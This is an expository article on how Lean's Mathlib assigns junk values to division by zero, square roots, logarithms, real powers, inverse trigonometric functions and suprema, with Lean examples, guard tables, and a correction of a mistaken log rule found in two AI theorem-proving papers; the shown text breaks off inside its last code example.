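# Junk values in Mathlib's analysis library: derivatives, integrals, infinite sums and suprema

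## Why Lean returns a value where mathematics says "undefined"

Lean is a programming language and an interactive theorem prover. People write mathematical statements and proofs in its formal language, and Lean checks that the proofs are correct. Most mathematics in Lean builds on Mathlib, a library of definitions and theorems that its users write and maintain. In Mathlib, every function returns a value at every input, even where a textbook would call the result undefined. For example, 1/0 is 0, and so are the derivative of |x| at 0, the integral of 1/x from 0 to 1, the infinite sum 1 + 1 + 1 + ..., and the supremum of the set of all real numbers.

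Lean users call these outputs junk values. Many theorems hold regardless of them. In others, the junk value changes what the theorem means, usually because the theorem omits a short hypothesis that a mathematician would leave unstated.

### What the kernel checks

Trust in Lean depends on a small component called the kernel. Users normally write proofs with tactics, commands such as `simp` (simplify) or `rw` (rewrite). Each tactic produces a proof term, a fully explicit proof in Lean's core logic, and the kernel's only function is to check these terms. According to Lean's manual, a bug in a tactic therefore does not threaten soundness.

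What the kernel certifies is that a proof establishes a formal statement. Here is one from Lean's core library, which Meiburg, Lessa and Soldati (2025), in *A Formalization of the Generalized Quantum Stein's Lemma in Lean*, use as their example:

```lean
theorem Nat.div_self {n : Nat} (H : 0 < n) : n / n = 1
```

The statement lists a natural number `n` and a hypothesis `H` that `n` is positive after the name, and the conclusion after the colon. If the kernel accepts a proof, the conclusion follows from the hypothesis, given the library's definitions of `/`, `<` and the rest. The kernel cannot check whether those definitions match what the author had in mind.

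The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means. Junk values concern only the meaning of the statement. The page describes increasingly strict checks, all of which test the validity of the proof. The strictest uses a tool called comparator, which builds a suspect proof in a sandbox, replays it through the kernel, and compares the theorem with a trusted copy of the statement. Even this check assumes that the trusted copy contains no human error.

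### Total functions and the choose-or-zero pattern

Division of real numbers in Lean has the type `ℝ → ℝ → ℝ`, which means it takes two real numbers and returns a real number. Like every Lean function used in mathematics, it is total, meaning that it returns a value for every input of its type. The type `ℝ` contains no element called "undefined", so `1 / 0` has to be some real number. An ordinary program could stop with an error here. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, explained in answer to a question by Steinitz (2024), in *fderivWithin Confusion*, that proofs have no runtime errors, so they have junk values instead.

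Mathlib defines 0⁻¹ as 0, and since a / b means a · b⁻¹, the junk value of a / 0 is 0 for every a. *Undefined values, or what do we get when we divide by zero?* (Paulson, 2021) reports the same definition in Isabelle/HOL and the other proof assistants of the HOL family. The Mathlib community keeps the convention because it leaves users with fewer side conditions to check, though some members dispute that this benefit justifies it.

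In analysis, the value of an operation is typically "the object with such-and-such a property", and such an object may fail to exist. Mathlib then splits the definition into two cases. If an object with the property exists, choose it; otherwise return 0. The supremum of a set of real numbers shows the pattern well. LeanSearch, a search tool for Mathlib, displays the definition of `sSup s`, the supremum of a set `s`. Stripped of Lean's notation, it comes to this:

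```text
if s has at least one element and some upper bound:
    pick a least upper bound of s
else:
    0
```

When the condition after `if` holds, the theorem `exists_isLUB` guarantees that the set has a least upper bound. `Classical.choose` uses this proof to return a least upper bound, which is unique because a set of reals has at most one. When the condition fails, the result is 0.

The derivative is defined in the same way, with one extra check. For a function between normed spaces, Mathlib's `fderivWithin`, the derivative at a point within a set, first checks whether 0 is a derivative and returns 0 if it is. Otherwise it chooses a derivative if one exists and returns 0 if none does. `Ring.inverse`, which works in any ring, likewise returns the inverse of an invertible element and 0 for everything else. Mathlib's documentation describes `Ring.inverse` as "somewhat ad hoc" but needed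 for calculus, among other things.

These definitions don't provide a way to compute anything, and no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary real function is differentiable at a point. The `if` relies on the law of excluded middle (either a derivative exists or it doesn't), and `Classical.choose` relies on the axiom of choice, one of Lean's three standard axioms. According to Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions*, Mathlib uses that axiom as freely as a classical mathematician would.

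Paulson describes another approach for limits, an operator whose value is an unknown real number when the limit does not exist. Anything we can prove about that number must be true of every real number. In Mathlib the value is known to be 0, so a proof can use that fact.

### Why 1 = 0 stays unprovable

Many people's first reaction to `1 / 0 = 0` is that it must break something. Boldt (2025) raised this worry on the Lean community's chat forum, in *Division by zero; integrating non-integrable functions*, after working through an introductory textbook. Many joke proofs of 1 = 0 hide a division by zero, and the worry is that one of them could slip into a long formal proof unnoticed.

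Take the most direct attempt:

1. 1 / 0 = 0, by the convention.
2. Multiply both sides by 0. This gives (1 / 0) · 0 = 0 · 0 = 0.
3. Cancel the two zeros on the left. This gives (1 / 0) · 0 = 1.
4. Compare steps 2 and 3. Therefore 1 = 0.

Lean accepts steps 1 and 2. Step 3 requires Mathlib's cancellation lemma `div_mul_cancel₀`, which states that a / b · b = a under the hypothesis b ≠ 0. Here b is 0, so the user would have to prove 0 ≠ 0, which is impossible. Bhavik Mehta noted in Boldt's thread that the usual "proofs" of 1 = 0 all fail in this way, because each relies on a theorem about division that does not apply.

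No other attempt can work either, because the convention adds no new axiom. It defines a function by cases, and that function exists whatever it is called. Logicians call such a definition conservative. Paulson explains that a theorem that does not mention division is as safe as before, and one that does is a true theorem about this slightly unusual function. If Mathlib's division were renamed `div'` throughout, every proof would still be valid, and readers would lose only their expectation of what the symbol means.

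Junk values therefore matter only when they enter a theorem's statement. Meiburg and colleagues illustrate this with Fermat's Last Theorem. Its statement involves positive whole numbers, addition, powers and ≠, and no junk value can affect any of these, even if the proof uses division and integrals throughout.

However, a junk value can enter a statement through a definition nested inside another definition. The same physicists faced this problem in their theorem about relative entropy, which measures how far apart two quantum states are. For some pairs of states, the relative entropy is infinite. A definition in the usual Mathlib style would have returned 0 for those pairs, changing the meaning of the final theorem without changing its wording. They instead used a number type that includes ∞, which made the algebra harder.

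### What happens when a guard is missing

A guard is a hypothesis or conclusion that rules out the junk value, like `0 < n` in the theorem above. Mathematicians usually leave guards unwritten on paper, and a reader who sees x / x = 1 assumes that x ≠ 0. Lean doesn't add this condition, so the formal statement also covers x = 0. The effect of including that case depends on the statement.

Returning a value is often harmless. In Lean, the identity (a + b) / c = a / c + b / c is true for all real a, b and c, because at c = 0 it reads 0 = 0 + 0. Omitting the hypothesis c ≠ 0 therefore does no harm, since the theorem still covers every case that mathematicians care about. Buzzard called this identity the canonical example in a discussion that Voss (2023) started in *Opaque junk values for partial functions*.

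The statement "for all real x, x / x = 1" omits the hypothesis x ≠ 0 and is false in Lean, where 0 / 0 = 0, although the informal claim is fine. This is annoying but fairly safe, since nobody can finish a proof of it.

Trivial statements are more dangerous because they can be proved. Consider the claim that for every positive real x there is a real y with x / y = y. On paper, this says that x has a square root, which takes some real analysis to prove. In Lean, y = 0 works, even for negative x, because x / 0 = 0. Voss gives the version for natural numbers, where division rounds down: for every n there is a k with n / k = k. If k must be positive, this fails at n = 2, since 2 / 1 is 2 and 2 / 2 is 1, but the formal statement has a one-line proof.

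The remaining possibility is a statement that is true and takes some argument to prove, but establishes less than its author intended. Suppose a theorem assumes a² + (b − 1)² = 0 and concludes a / b = 0. The author means that a is 0 and b is nonzero, which is correct because the assumption forces a = 0 and b = 1. But the formal conclusion is equivalent only to "a = 0 or b = 0". Boldt describes the reading habit that causes the trouble. On seeing a / b = 0, he would conclude a = 0 without thinking of b = 0. Anyone who needs a = 0 has to prove it again from the assumption.

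In Lean, the examples look like this:

```lean
import Mathlib

-- harmless omission
example (a b c : ℝ) : (a + b) / c = a / c + b / c := add_div a b c

-- false statement: Lean proves its negation
example : ¬ ∀ x : ℝ, x / x = 1 := by
  intro h
  have h0 := h 0
  simp at h0

-- trivial statement: the junk value is the witness
example (x : ℝ) : ∃ y : ℝ, x / y = y := ⟨0, div_zero x⟩

-- what the conclusion a / b = 0 really amounts to
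example (a b : ℝ) : a / b = 0 ↔ a = 0 ∨ b = 0 := div_eq_zero_iff
```

The effect of a junk value depends on where the unguarded operation appears in the statement. In a conclusion, the junk value can make the claim true automatically, as with the square root, or make it false, as with x / x = 1. In a hypothesis, it can admit extra objects. For example, "If a / b = 0, then a = 0" is false in Lean, because a = 5 and b = 0 satisfy the hypothesis but not the conclusion. If the extra objects do satisfy the conclusion, the theorem is still true, but its proof has to cover them too. A junk value can also make a hypothesis impossible to satisfy. A theorem that assumes "x / x = 1 for all real x" is vacuous, because the assumption is false and any conclusion follows from it.

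Formal versions of the Riemann hypothesis came close to this kind of trouble. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of the Riemann zeta function ζ(s), which has no value at s = 1 because it grows without bound there. Mathlib's definition returns (γ − log 4π) / 2 at that point, or about −0.98, where γ is Euler's constant. *Some Junk Theorems in Lean*, a collection of formally verified oddities, includes this value and traces it to the convention for division by zero. As James Hanson explained in Boldt's thread, some innocent-looking formal versions of the hypothesis would have been false if the value had been 0, because s = 1 would have counted as a zero and is not on the line where the zeros are supposed to be. It took a real proof to show that the value is not 0. Mathlib's own statement of the hypothesis includes the condition s ≠ 1 regardless.

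### The nonzero test

Sometimes a statement's existing hypothesis already rules out division by zero. If a / b = 3, then b cannot be 0, because a / 0 is 0 and 0 is not 3. Mathlib's lemma `div_ne_zero_iff` gives the general fact that a / b ≠ 0 exactly when a ≠ 0 and b ≠ 0. So "if a / b = 3, then a = 3b" needs no extra hypothesis, but "if a / b = 0, then a = 0" needs b ≠ 0.

The same inference works for any operation that follows the choose-or-zero pattern. If the output is not 0, the definition did not reach its final `else 0`, so the object exists. A claim that an integral equals 3, or that a sum is greater than 0, therefore implies that the integral or sum exists. The nonzero test identifies such claims by replacing the operation with 0 and checking whether the claim still holds. "= 3" and "> 0" become false, so they exclude the junk value. "= 0", "≥ 0" and, for any nonnegative C, "≤ C"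 remain true, so they do not exclude it.

Analysts often prove that an integral or sum is at most C to show that it is finite. In Lean, a divergent integral has the value 0 and satisfies this bound for every C ≥ 0, so the bound alone doesn't show that the integral converges.

The test works in one direction only. An output of 0 does not show that the object is missing, since 0 / 5 is legitimately 0. The test also applies only to the operation itself, not to a larger expression containing it. In Lean, 1 / 0 + 3 equals 3, which is nonzero, but the division is still junk. Likewise, ζ(1) is nonzero in Mathlib even though the formula that defines it contains a junk division that returns 0.

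## Logarithms, square roots and real powers outside their usual domain

Square roots, logarithms, real powers and inverse sines appear constantly in competition problems, and Mathlib extends each of them to real inputs outside its usual domain. Only the square root returns 0 for all the extra inputs. The others mostly return something else, so a nonzero result doesn't show that the input was in the usual domain. For example, log x = 3 does not imply that x is positive.

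### Square roots

Mathlib's `Real.sqrt` replaces a negative input with 0 and then takes the ordinary square root, so √(−4) = √0 = 0. In general, √x = 0 if and only if x ≤ 0 (lemma `Real.sqrt_eq_zero'`).

The nonzero test does work here. If √x = 3, then x cannot be negative, because the root would be 0, so x = 9. An equation between two roots is less safe, since both sides can be junk at the same time. Consider

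√(x − 1) = √(−x).

On paper this has no real solution. The left side needs x ≥ 1, the right side needs x ≤ 0, and no number satisfies both. In Mathlib there are three cases:

- If x > 1, the left side is positive and the right side is 0.
- If x < 0, the left side is 0 and the right side is positive.
- If 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, neither x − 1 nor −x is positive, so both sides are 0.

The solution set is therefore the interval [0, 1]. A formal statement that the equation has no real solution is false, and a theorem with the equation as a hypothesis must hold for every x in that interval. Adding the guards 1 ≤ x and x ≤ 0 restores the textbook meaning. These guards contradict each other, so the proof that no solution exists doesn't use the equation, and a student would solve the problem the same way.

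The second problem of the 1962 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) shows a guard that does more work. In its usual form, it asks for the real x that satisfy √(3 − x) − √(x + 1) > 1/2, and the answer is −1 ≤ x < 1 − √31/8, where the upper bound is about 0.304. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, an audit of Lean problem sets, reproduce a formal version with three hypotheses:

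- 0 ≤ 3 − x
- 0 ≤ x + 1
- 1/2 < √(3 − x) − √(x + 1)

The conclusion is that x lies in the stated range. Without the first two hypotheses, x = −5 is a counterexample. The roots are √8, about 2.83, and √(−4), which is 0 in Mathlib. Their difference exceeds 1/2, so the remaining hypothesis holds, but the conclusion fails because it requires −1 ≤ −5.

Without the hypothesis 0 ≤ x + 1, the statement is false for every x below −1, because √(3 − x) is then more than 2 and √(x + 1) is 0. Omitting only 0 ≤ 3 − x would be harmless, because when x is above 3, √(3 − x) is 0 and the difference is negative, so the inequality already excludes these values.

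That guard, 0 ≤ x + 1, is equivalent to −1 ≤ x, which is half of the answer. On paper, the solver derives this lower bound from the fact that √(x + 1) has to exist, but in Lean the person writing the statement has to supply it as a hypothesis, so only the upper bound is left to prove.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues have a different complaint about this formal version, that it does not specify √(3 − x) − √(x + 1) > 0. They add that the omission may not matter, and it doesn't, because the inequality already makes the difference larger than 1/2. They compare this version with one that takes the square root of the whole difference and has the upper bound 1 − √127/32. That version includes the condition that the difference is at least 0, which is also unnecessary because the outer root can only exceed 1/2 if its input is positive. Both versions do need the condition −1 ≤ x.

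The following Lean code checks the two examples:

```lean
import Mathlib

-- the solution set is exactly [0, 1]
example (x : ℝ) :
    Real.sqrt (x - 1) = Real.sqrt (-x) ↔ 0 ≤ x ∧ x ≤ 1 := by
  constructor
  · intro h
    constructor
    · by_contra hx
      have h1 : Real.sqrt (x - 1) = 0 :=
        Real.sqrt_eq_zero'.mpr (by linarith)
      have h2 : 0 < Real.sqrt (-x) := Real.sqrt_pos.mpr (by linarith)
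      linarith
    · by_contra hx
      have h1 : 0 < Real.sqrt (x - 1) := Real.sqrt_pos.mpr (by linarith)
      have h2 : Real.sqrt (-x) = 0 :=
        Real.sqrt_eq_zero'.mpr (by linarith)
      linarith
  · rintro ⟨h0, h1⟩
    have h2 : Real.sqrt (x - 1) = 0 :=
      Real.sqrt_eq_zero'.mpr (by linarith)
    have h3 : Real.sqrt (-x) = 0 := Real.sqrt_eq_zero'.mpr (by linarith)
    rw [h2, h3]

-- IMO 1962 problem 2 without its domain hypotheses is false
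example : ¬ ∀ x : ℝ,
    1 / 2 < Real.sqrt (3 - x) - Real.sqrt (x + 1) →
    -1 ≤ x ∧ x < 1 - Real.sqrt 31 / 8 := by
  intro h
  have h1 : Real.sqrt (-5 + 1) = 0 :=
    Real.sqrt_eq_zero'.mpr (by norm_num)
  have h2 : 1 < Real.sqrt (3 - -5) :=
    (Real.lt_sqrt (by norm_num)).mpr (by norm_num)
  have h3 := h (-5) (by linarith)
  linarith [h3.1]
```

### Logarithms

For positive x, `Real.log x` is the natural logarithm. Mathlib defines it as 0 at 0 and as log |x| for negative x, so log(−2) = log 2 ≈ 0.69. The lemma `Real.log_eq_zero` states that log x = 0 exactly when x is 0, 1 or −1.

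In April 2020, Mathlib still defined the logarithm of a negative number x as 0, and Gouezel (2020), in *definition of real log*, proposed log |x| instead on the Lean community's chat forum. With this definition, log(xy) = log x + log y holds for all nonzero x and y, and the derivative of log is 1/x everywhere away from 0. Both facts become easier to apply, because it is often easier to prove that a number is nonzero than that it is positive. Scott Morrison added that the new values would equal the real part of the complex logarithm, and Mario Carneiro noted that ln |x| is already familiar from introductory calculus.

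Carneiro was less sure that the square root should do the same. He thought the only reasonable values for √(−4) were 0 and 2. Choosing 2 means defining the square root as √|x|, which would make √(xy) = √x · √y true for all real x and y. But the square root would no longer be monotone, since −4 ≤ 1 while √(−4) = 2 would exceed √1 = 1. With the value 0, x ≤ y always implies √x ≤ √y, and Mathlib's lemma for this needs no sign hypothesis, but the product rule does.

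The extra values of log can turn a false claim into a provable one. No positive real number equals its own logarithm, because log x ≤ x − 1 for every positive x. In Lean, though, log 0 = 0, so "there is a real x with log x = x" has a one-line proof:

```lean
example : ∃ x : ℝ, Real.log x = x := ⟨0, Real.log_zero⟩
```

The equation even has a second solution, at about −0.567, because log 0.567 is about −0.567.

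Logarithms to other bases inherit these values. Mathlib defines `Real.logb b x`, the logarithm of x to base b, as log x divided by log b. So the logarithm of −8 is 3 both to base 2 and to base −2. For the bases 0, 1 and −1, log b is 0, so every logarithm is 0 because Mathlib defines division by zero as 0.

### Real powers

Mathlib has several power operations. When the exponent is a natural number, x^n is repeated multiplication and nothing unusual happens. When the exponent is a real number, Lean uses `Real.rpow`, which Mathlib defines as the real part of the complex power. For positive x this gives the usual exp(y log x). For negative x it gives

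x^y = exp(y log |x|) · cos(πy).

The cosine comes from the complex logarithm. Take (−8)^(1/3), which most readers would expect to be −2:

1. A negative number has many complex logarithms, which differ by multiples of 2πi. Mathlib picks the one whose imaginary part is greater than −π and at most π. For −8 this is log 8 + πi.
2. Multiplying by 1/3 gives log 2 + (π/3)i.
3. The exponential of that number is 2 · (cos(π/3) + i sin(π/3)), which equals 1 + i√3.
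4. The real part is 1.

In Mathlib, (−8)^(1/3) = 1. The number −8 has three complex cube roots: −2, 1 + i√3 and 1 − i√3. The definition takes the real part of 1 + i√3, so the result is not a cube root of −8. Mathlib's documentation calls the definition for negative x "somewhat arbitrary".

For negative x, whole-number exponents still give the right answer, because cos(πn) is 1 for even n and −1 for odd n. For example, (−2)^3 = 8 · (−1) = −8. The exponent 1/2 gives 0 for every negative x, since cos(π/2) = 0, and this agrees with `Real.sqrt`. Cube roots and most other fractional powers give surprising values. For instance, (−8)^(2/3) is 4 · cos(2π/3) = −2, while the square of the ordinary cube root of −8 is 4.

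Mathlib's definition of real powers for negative bases can easily make a formal statement about cube roots wrong. "Every real number equals x^(1/3) for some real x" is true on paper, where x is the cube of the number, but false in Lean. If x is negative, Lean's x^(1/3) is half the cube root of |x|, which is positive, so no x gives −2. It is safer to write "y is the cube root of x" as y^3 = x, with a natural-number exponent.

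In Lean, the exponent needs a type annotation, as in `(1 / 3 : ℝ)`. Without it, Lean treats 1 / 3 as division of natural numbers, which rounds down to 0, and x^0 is 1. Both versions give 1 for −8, but for 8 the real exponent gives 2 and the natural-number exponent gives 1.

In Mathlib, 0^0 = 1, which keeps x^0 = 1 true for all real x, and 0^y = 0 for every other real y. This includes negative y, where the power is conventionally undefined or infinite, and it agrees with 0⁻¹ = 0. Some reasonable-looking inequalities are false as a result. For example, "if 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, then x^(−1/2) ≥ 1" fails at x = 0, where the power is 0, so the hypothesis has to be 0 < x ≤ 1.

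### Inverse sine and cosine

The sine of a real number lies between −1 and 1, so arcsin x is conventionally defined only for x in that range. Mathlib replaces any other input with the nearer endpoint, so arcsin x is π/2 for x > 1 and −π/2 for x < −1. Likewise, arccos x is 0 for x > 1 and π for x < −1.

With this choice, arcsin is continuous on the whole real line and never decreases, so Mathlib can state both facts without a domain condition. Also, arcsin x = 0 exactly when x = 0. Because the junk values are ±π/2, a nonzero value of arcsin x does not show that x was in the usual domain, but a value strictly between −π/2 and π/2 does. If arcsin x = π/2, we only know that x ≥ 1. Likewise, arccos x = 0 means x = 1 under the usual definition but only x ≥ 1 in Lean.

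Some identities, such as cos(arcsin x) = √(1 − x²), hold for every x even though they contain two junk values. At x = 2 the left side is cos(π/2) = 0 and the right side is √(−3) = 0.

### Which laws need a guard

For each common law, the table lists the condition that Mathlib's lemma assumes and a counterexample to the law without that condition. Lemma names omit the prefix `Real.`, and the exponents are real numbers.

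| Law | Guard | Lemma | Without the guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| log(xy) = log x + log y | x ≠ 0 and y ≠ 0 | `log_mul` | x = 0, y = 2: left 0, right 0.69 |
| log(x/y) = log x − log y | x ≠ 0 and y ≠ 0 | `log_div` | x = 2, y = 0: left 0, right 0.69 |
| exp(log x) = x | x > 0 | `exp_log` | x = −2: left 2, right −2 |
| if x ≤ y, then log x ≤ log y | x > 0 | `log_le_log` | x = −3, y = 2: 1.10 is more than 0.69 |
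| log √x = (log x)/2 | x ≥ 0 | `log_sqrt` | x = −4: left 0, right 0.69 |
| √(xy) = √x · √y | x ≥ 0 or y ≥ 0 | `sqrt_mul`, `sqrt_mul'` | x = y = −1: left 1, right 0 |
| (√x)² = x | x ≥ 0 | `sq_sqrt` | x = −4: left 0, right −4 |
| √(x²) = x | x ≥ 0 | `sqrt_sq` | x = −3: left 3, right −3 |
| if √x = √y, then x = y | x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0 | `sqrt_inj` | x = −1, y = −2: both roots are 0 |
| x^(yz) = (x^y)^z | x ≥ 0 | `rpow_mul` | x = −8, y = 1/3, z = 3: left −8, right 1 |
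| x^(y+z) = x^y · x^z | x > 0 | `rpow_add` | x = −1, y = z = 1/2: left −1, right 0 |
| (xy)^z = x^z · y^z | x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0 | `mul_rpow` | x = y = −1, z = 1/2: left 1, right 0 |
| sin(arcsin x) = x | −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 | `sin_arcsin` | x = 2: left 1, right 2 |

Not every row involves a junk value. √(x²) = x fails at −3 in any textbook, since √9 is 3.

Some of these laws need weaker hypotheses in Mathlib than in textbooks. Textbooks state log(xy) = log x + log y only for positive x and y, but Mathlib's log x equals log |x|, so the law holds whenever neither is 0. The product law for roots, √(xy) = √x · √y, needs only one nonnegative factor. For example, if x = 4 and y = −9, both sides are 0, because √(−36) = 0 and √4 · √(−9) = 2 · 0. The law fails only when both factors are negative, because √(xy) is then positive while √x · √y is 0.

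Mathlib often provides a version of a law that drops the usual hypothesis and has a different right-hand side. For all real x, (√x)² is the larger of x and 0, and √(x²) is |x|. These versions are useful when the sign of x cannot be established, and they give the value outside the familiar law's domain.

For a natural number or an integer n, log(x^n) = n log x holds for every real x, and Mathlib states it with no hypothesis on x. The identity can fail for a real exponent. With x = −8 and exponent 1/3, the left side is log 1 = 0 and the right side is (log 8)/3, or about 0.69.

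The power-of-a-power law, (x^y)^z = x^(y · z), is the one most likely to mislead, because its counterexample looks like an ordinary calculation. Cubing a cube root should return the original number, but in Mathlib the real power (−8)^(1/3) is 1, so its cube is 1 instead of −8. The real power keeps only the real part of the complex power, 1 + i√3, so i√3 is lost before the cubing. For complex numbers, Mathlib's law requires the imaginary part of y · log x to be greater than −π and at most π. Here it is π/3, so the law applies, and (1 + i√3)^3 is −8.

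A different type can remove the need for a guard. Mathlib also has a logarithm on the nonnegative reals extended by ∞, with log 0 = −∞ and log ∞ = ∞, and it satisfies log(xy) = log x + log y for all x and y.

### A wrong rule for log in two papers

Two recent papers on AI theorem proving state incorrectly that `Real.log x` is 0 for all x ≤ 0. This is true at 0 and −1 but false for every other negative number. Ammanamanchi and colleagues make the claim in an appendix on Lean's pitfalls. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (Chen, Chen, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes a ByteDance theorem-proving system that uses a language model during training to judge whether proposed lemmas are provable. The model's prompt includes the same claim in a reference list of junk values.

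A reviewer who assumed that Mathlib's log is 0 at negative numbers would reject some true statements, such as log(x²) = 2 log x for all real x. At x = −3, that assumption makes the left side log 9, about 2.20, and the right side 0. In Mathlib, log(−3) = log 3, so both sides are about 2.20. The same assumption would make the product law for nonzero numbers, log(xy) = log x + log y, appear to fail at x = −2 and y = −3.

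The reviewer would also accept some false statements, which is the more serious mistake if the review is meant to find missing guards. One example is "if log x > 0, then x > 1". Under the wrong rule, log x is never positive for x ≤ 0, so no guard seems necessary. In Mathlib, log(−2) is positive, so the statement is false. Another example is "log √x = (log x)/2 for all real x". Under the wrong rule, both sides are 0 for negative x, but in Mathlib the right side is log 2 at x = −4.

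Wrongly assuming that Mathlib sets log x = 0 for negative x still leads to the correct conclusion about some other statements. For example, the claim that exp(log x) = x for all real x is false under both the assumed rule and Mathlib's actual definition. At x = −2, the assumed rule gives exp(log x) = 1 and Mathlib's definition gives 2, neither of which equals −2.

The judge's prompt is also inconsistent with itself. As an example of a missing hypothesis, it uses the fact that the derivative of log is 1/x and suggests the guard x ≠ 0. If log were 0 on all negative numbers, its derivative there would be 0, and x ≠ 0 would not be enough. The formula holds at −2 only because Mathlib uses log |x|. (At 0 it needs no guard either, since both sides return 0.)

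Ammanamanchi and colleagues also state that arcsin x is 0 when |x| > 1, but Mathlib returns π/2 for x > 1 and −π/2 for x < −1. A reader who relied on their claim would wrongly conclude that "if arcsin x = 0, then x = 0" fails at x = 2, and that "if arcsin x = π/2, then x = 1" is true. In Mathlib the first statement is true, and the second is false because arcsin 2 is also π/2.

The consequences probably differ between the papers. The audit's automatic checker flags a logarithm or root when it cannot prove that the input is in the usual domain, so the output value shouldn't affect what it flags. In *Seed-Prover 1.5*, the judge receives the list directly, with an instruction to mark a statement incorrect if a junk value makes it fail. A capable model might apply the correct rule instead of the entry, but the prompt makes the wrong verdict more likely.

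The rule for log matches Mathlib's behavior before the 2020 change, so it may simply be out of date. Two lines of Lean are enough to check it:

```lean
example : Real.log (-2) = Real.log 2 := Real.log_neg_eq_log 2
example : Real.log (-2) ≠ 0 := Real.log_ne_zero.mpr (by norm_num)
```

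## Suprema and infima of empty or unbounded sets

For a set s of real numbers, Mathlib's `sSup s` is the least upper bound if s is nonempty and bounded above, and 0 otherwise. It is therefore 0 for both the empty set and {1, 2, 3, ...}.

Mathlib defines the infimum, or greatest lower bound, `sInf s` as −sSup(−s), where −s contains the negatives of the elements of s. If s is the interval (2, ∞), then −s is (−∞, −2), which has supremum −2, so the infimum of s is 2. If s is (−∞, 2), then −s has no upper bound, so its `sSup` is 0 and `sInf s` is −0 = 0. The same definition gives 0 whenever s is empty or not bounded below.

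For a function f, the indexed supremum `⨆ x, f x` means `sSup (Set.range f)`, the supremum of the set of values of f. The infimum `⨅ x, f x` works the same way with `sInf`, so both have the same junk value as `sSup` and `sInf`.

### The same sets in types with infinity

The junk value is specific to types such as ℝ that have no infinite elements. Mathlib's extended reals, `EReal`, add −∞ and ∞, and its extended nonnegative reals, `ENNReal`, run from 0 to ∞. Both are complete lattices, in which `sSup s` is always the least upper bound of `s`, according to Mathlib's documentation.

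| | ℝ | `EReal` | `ENNReal` |
|---|---|---|---|
| supremum of {1, 2, 3, ...} | 0 | ∞ | ∞ |
| supremum of the empty set | 0 | −∞ | 0 |
| infimum of the empty set | 0 | ∞ | ∞ |

Every number is an upper bound of the empty set, because the set has no elements that could exceed it. The least upper bound is therefore the smallest number in the type, if there is one. In `ENNReal` that number is 0, so 0 is the correct supremum. ℝ has no smallest number, so the empty set has no supremum there, and Mathlib's value of 0 is a junk value.

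### Which order lemmas need a guard

In ℝ, Mathlib sets `sSup s` to 0 when `s` is empty or has no upper bound. This value is too small for a set with no upper bound, whose supremum should be ∞, and too large for the empty set, whose supremum should be −∞. So a lemma that bounds `sSup s` from below needs the hypothesis `BddAbove s` (s has an upper bound), and a lemma that bounds it from above needs `s.Nonempty`. The table lists the main laws, the hypotheses they need in Mathlib, and a counterexample in ℝ for each law when its hypotheses are dropped.

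| Law | Guard | Lemma | Without the guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| if a is in s, then a ≤ sSup s | s bounded above | `le_csSup` | s = [0, ∞), a = 1: sSup s is 0 |
| if every element of s is at most a, then sSup s ≤ a | s nonempty | `csSup_le` | s = ∅, a = −1: sSup s is 0 |
| if b < sSup s, then some element of s exceeds b | s nonempty | `exists_lt_of_lt_csSup` | s = ∅, b = −1: no element exists |
| if s ⊆ t, then sSup s ≤ sSup t | s nonempty, t bounded above | `csSup_le_csSup` | s = {1}, t = [0, ∞): left 1, right 0 |
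| sSup (s ∪ t) = max(sSup s, sSup t) | both sets nonempty and bounded above | `csSup_union` | s = {−1}, t = ∅: left −1, right 0 |
| sInf s ≤ sSup s | s bounded above and below | `Real.sInf_le_sSup` | s = [1, ∞): left 1, right 0 |

In the last row, the infimum of the interval [1, ∞) is greater than its supremum. The empty set in ℝ satisfies the law that the infimum is at most the supremum, because both values are 0.

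For real numbers, a sign condition can replace one of the guards. If every element of s is at most a and a ≥ 0, then sSup s ≤ a even when s is empty, because sSup ∅ = 0. Mathlib states this as `Real.sSup_le`. Similarly, by `Real.sSup_nonneg`, if every element of s is nonnegative, then sSup s ≥ 0, with no further hypothesis.

Some laws hold without assuming that the sets are nonempty or bounded above. For example, if every element of s is at most some element of t, and every element of t is at most some element of s, then the two suprema are equal. No further assumption is needed because the condition forces the sets to be both empty, both unbounded above, or both nonempty and bounded above.

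### How boundedness disappears

Mathematicians often write "sup f < ∞" to mean that f is bounded above. A natural translation into Lean is "there is a real M with sSup (range f) ≤ M", but this is true for every function f, because sSup (range f) is always a real number and M can be that number. The statement would still be trivial if Mathlib had chosen a real number other than 0 as the junk value.

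In Mathlib, a hypothesis that bounds a real-valued supremum from above can hold even when the function is unbounded. In ordinary mathematics, if the supremum of |f| is at most 1, then |f(x)| ≤ 1 for every x. In Lean, f(x) = x is a counterexample. The values of |x| fill [0, ∞), which is unbounded above, so Mathlib defines their supremum as 0. This satisfies the hypothesis, but |f(2)| = 2.

The same mistake can spoil the definition of uniform convergence. Textbooks often say that functions fₙ converge uniformly to g if the supremum of |fₙ(x) − g(x)| over all x tends to 0. Suppose a formal theorem takes this as a hypothesis and concludes that g is continuous if every fₙ is. For a counterexample, let fₙ(x) = x for every n, and let g be 1 at 0 and 0 elsewhere. Then |fₙ − g| is unbounded, so its supremum in Mathlib is 0 for every n, and the hypothesis holds. But g is not continuous, and fₙ does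 not converge to g at x = 2. Mathlib's predicate `TendstoUniformly` avoids the problem by bounding the distance at each x instead of taking a supremum.

The nonzero test still works for `sSup`. If sSup s = 3, then s is nonempty and bounded above, and 3 is its least upper bound. A supremum of 0 doesn't guarantee this, because Mathlib also assigns 0 to every function without an upper bound, such as f(x) = x or f(x) = x³.

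```lean
import Mathlib

-- trivial statement: every function has such an M
example (f : ℝ → ℝ) : ∃ M : ℝ, sSup (Set.range f) ≤ M := ⟨_, le_rfl⟩

-- false statement: f x = x is a counterexample
example : ¬ ∀ f : ℝ → ℝ, (⨆ x, |f x|) ≤ 1 → ∀ x, |f x| ≤ 1 := by
  intro h
  have hb : ¬ BddAbove (Set.range fun x : ℝ => |x|) := by
    rintro ⟨M, hM⟩
    have h1 : |M + 1| ≤ M := hM ⟨M + 1, rfl⟩
    linarith [le_abs_self (M + 1)]
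  have h2 : (⨆ x : ℝ, |x|) = 0 := Real.iSup_of_not_bddAbove hb
  have h3 : |(2 : ℝ)| ≤ 1 := h (fun x => x) (h2.le.trans zero_le_one) 2
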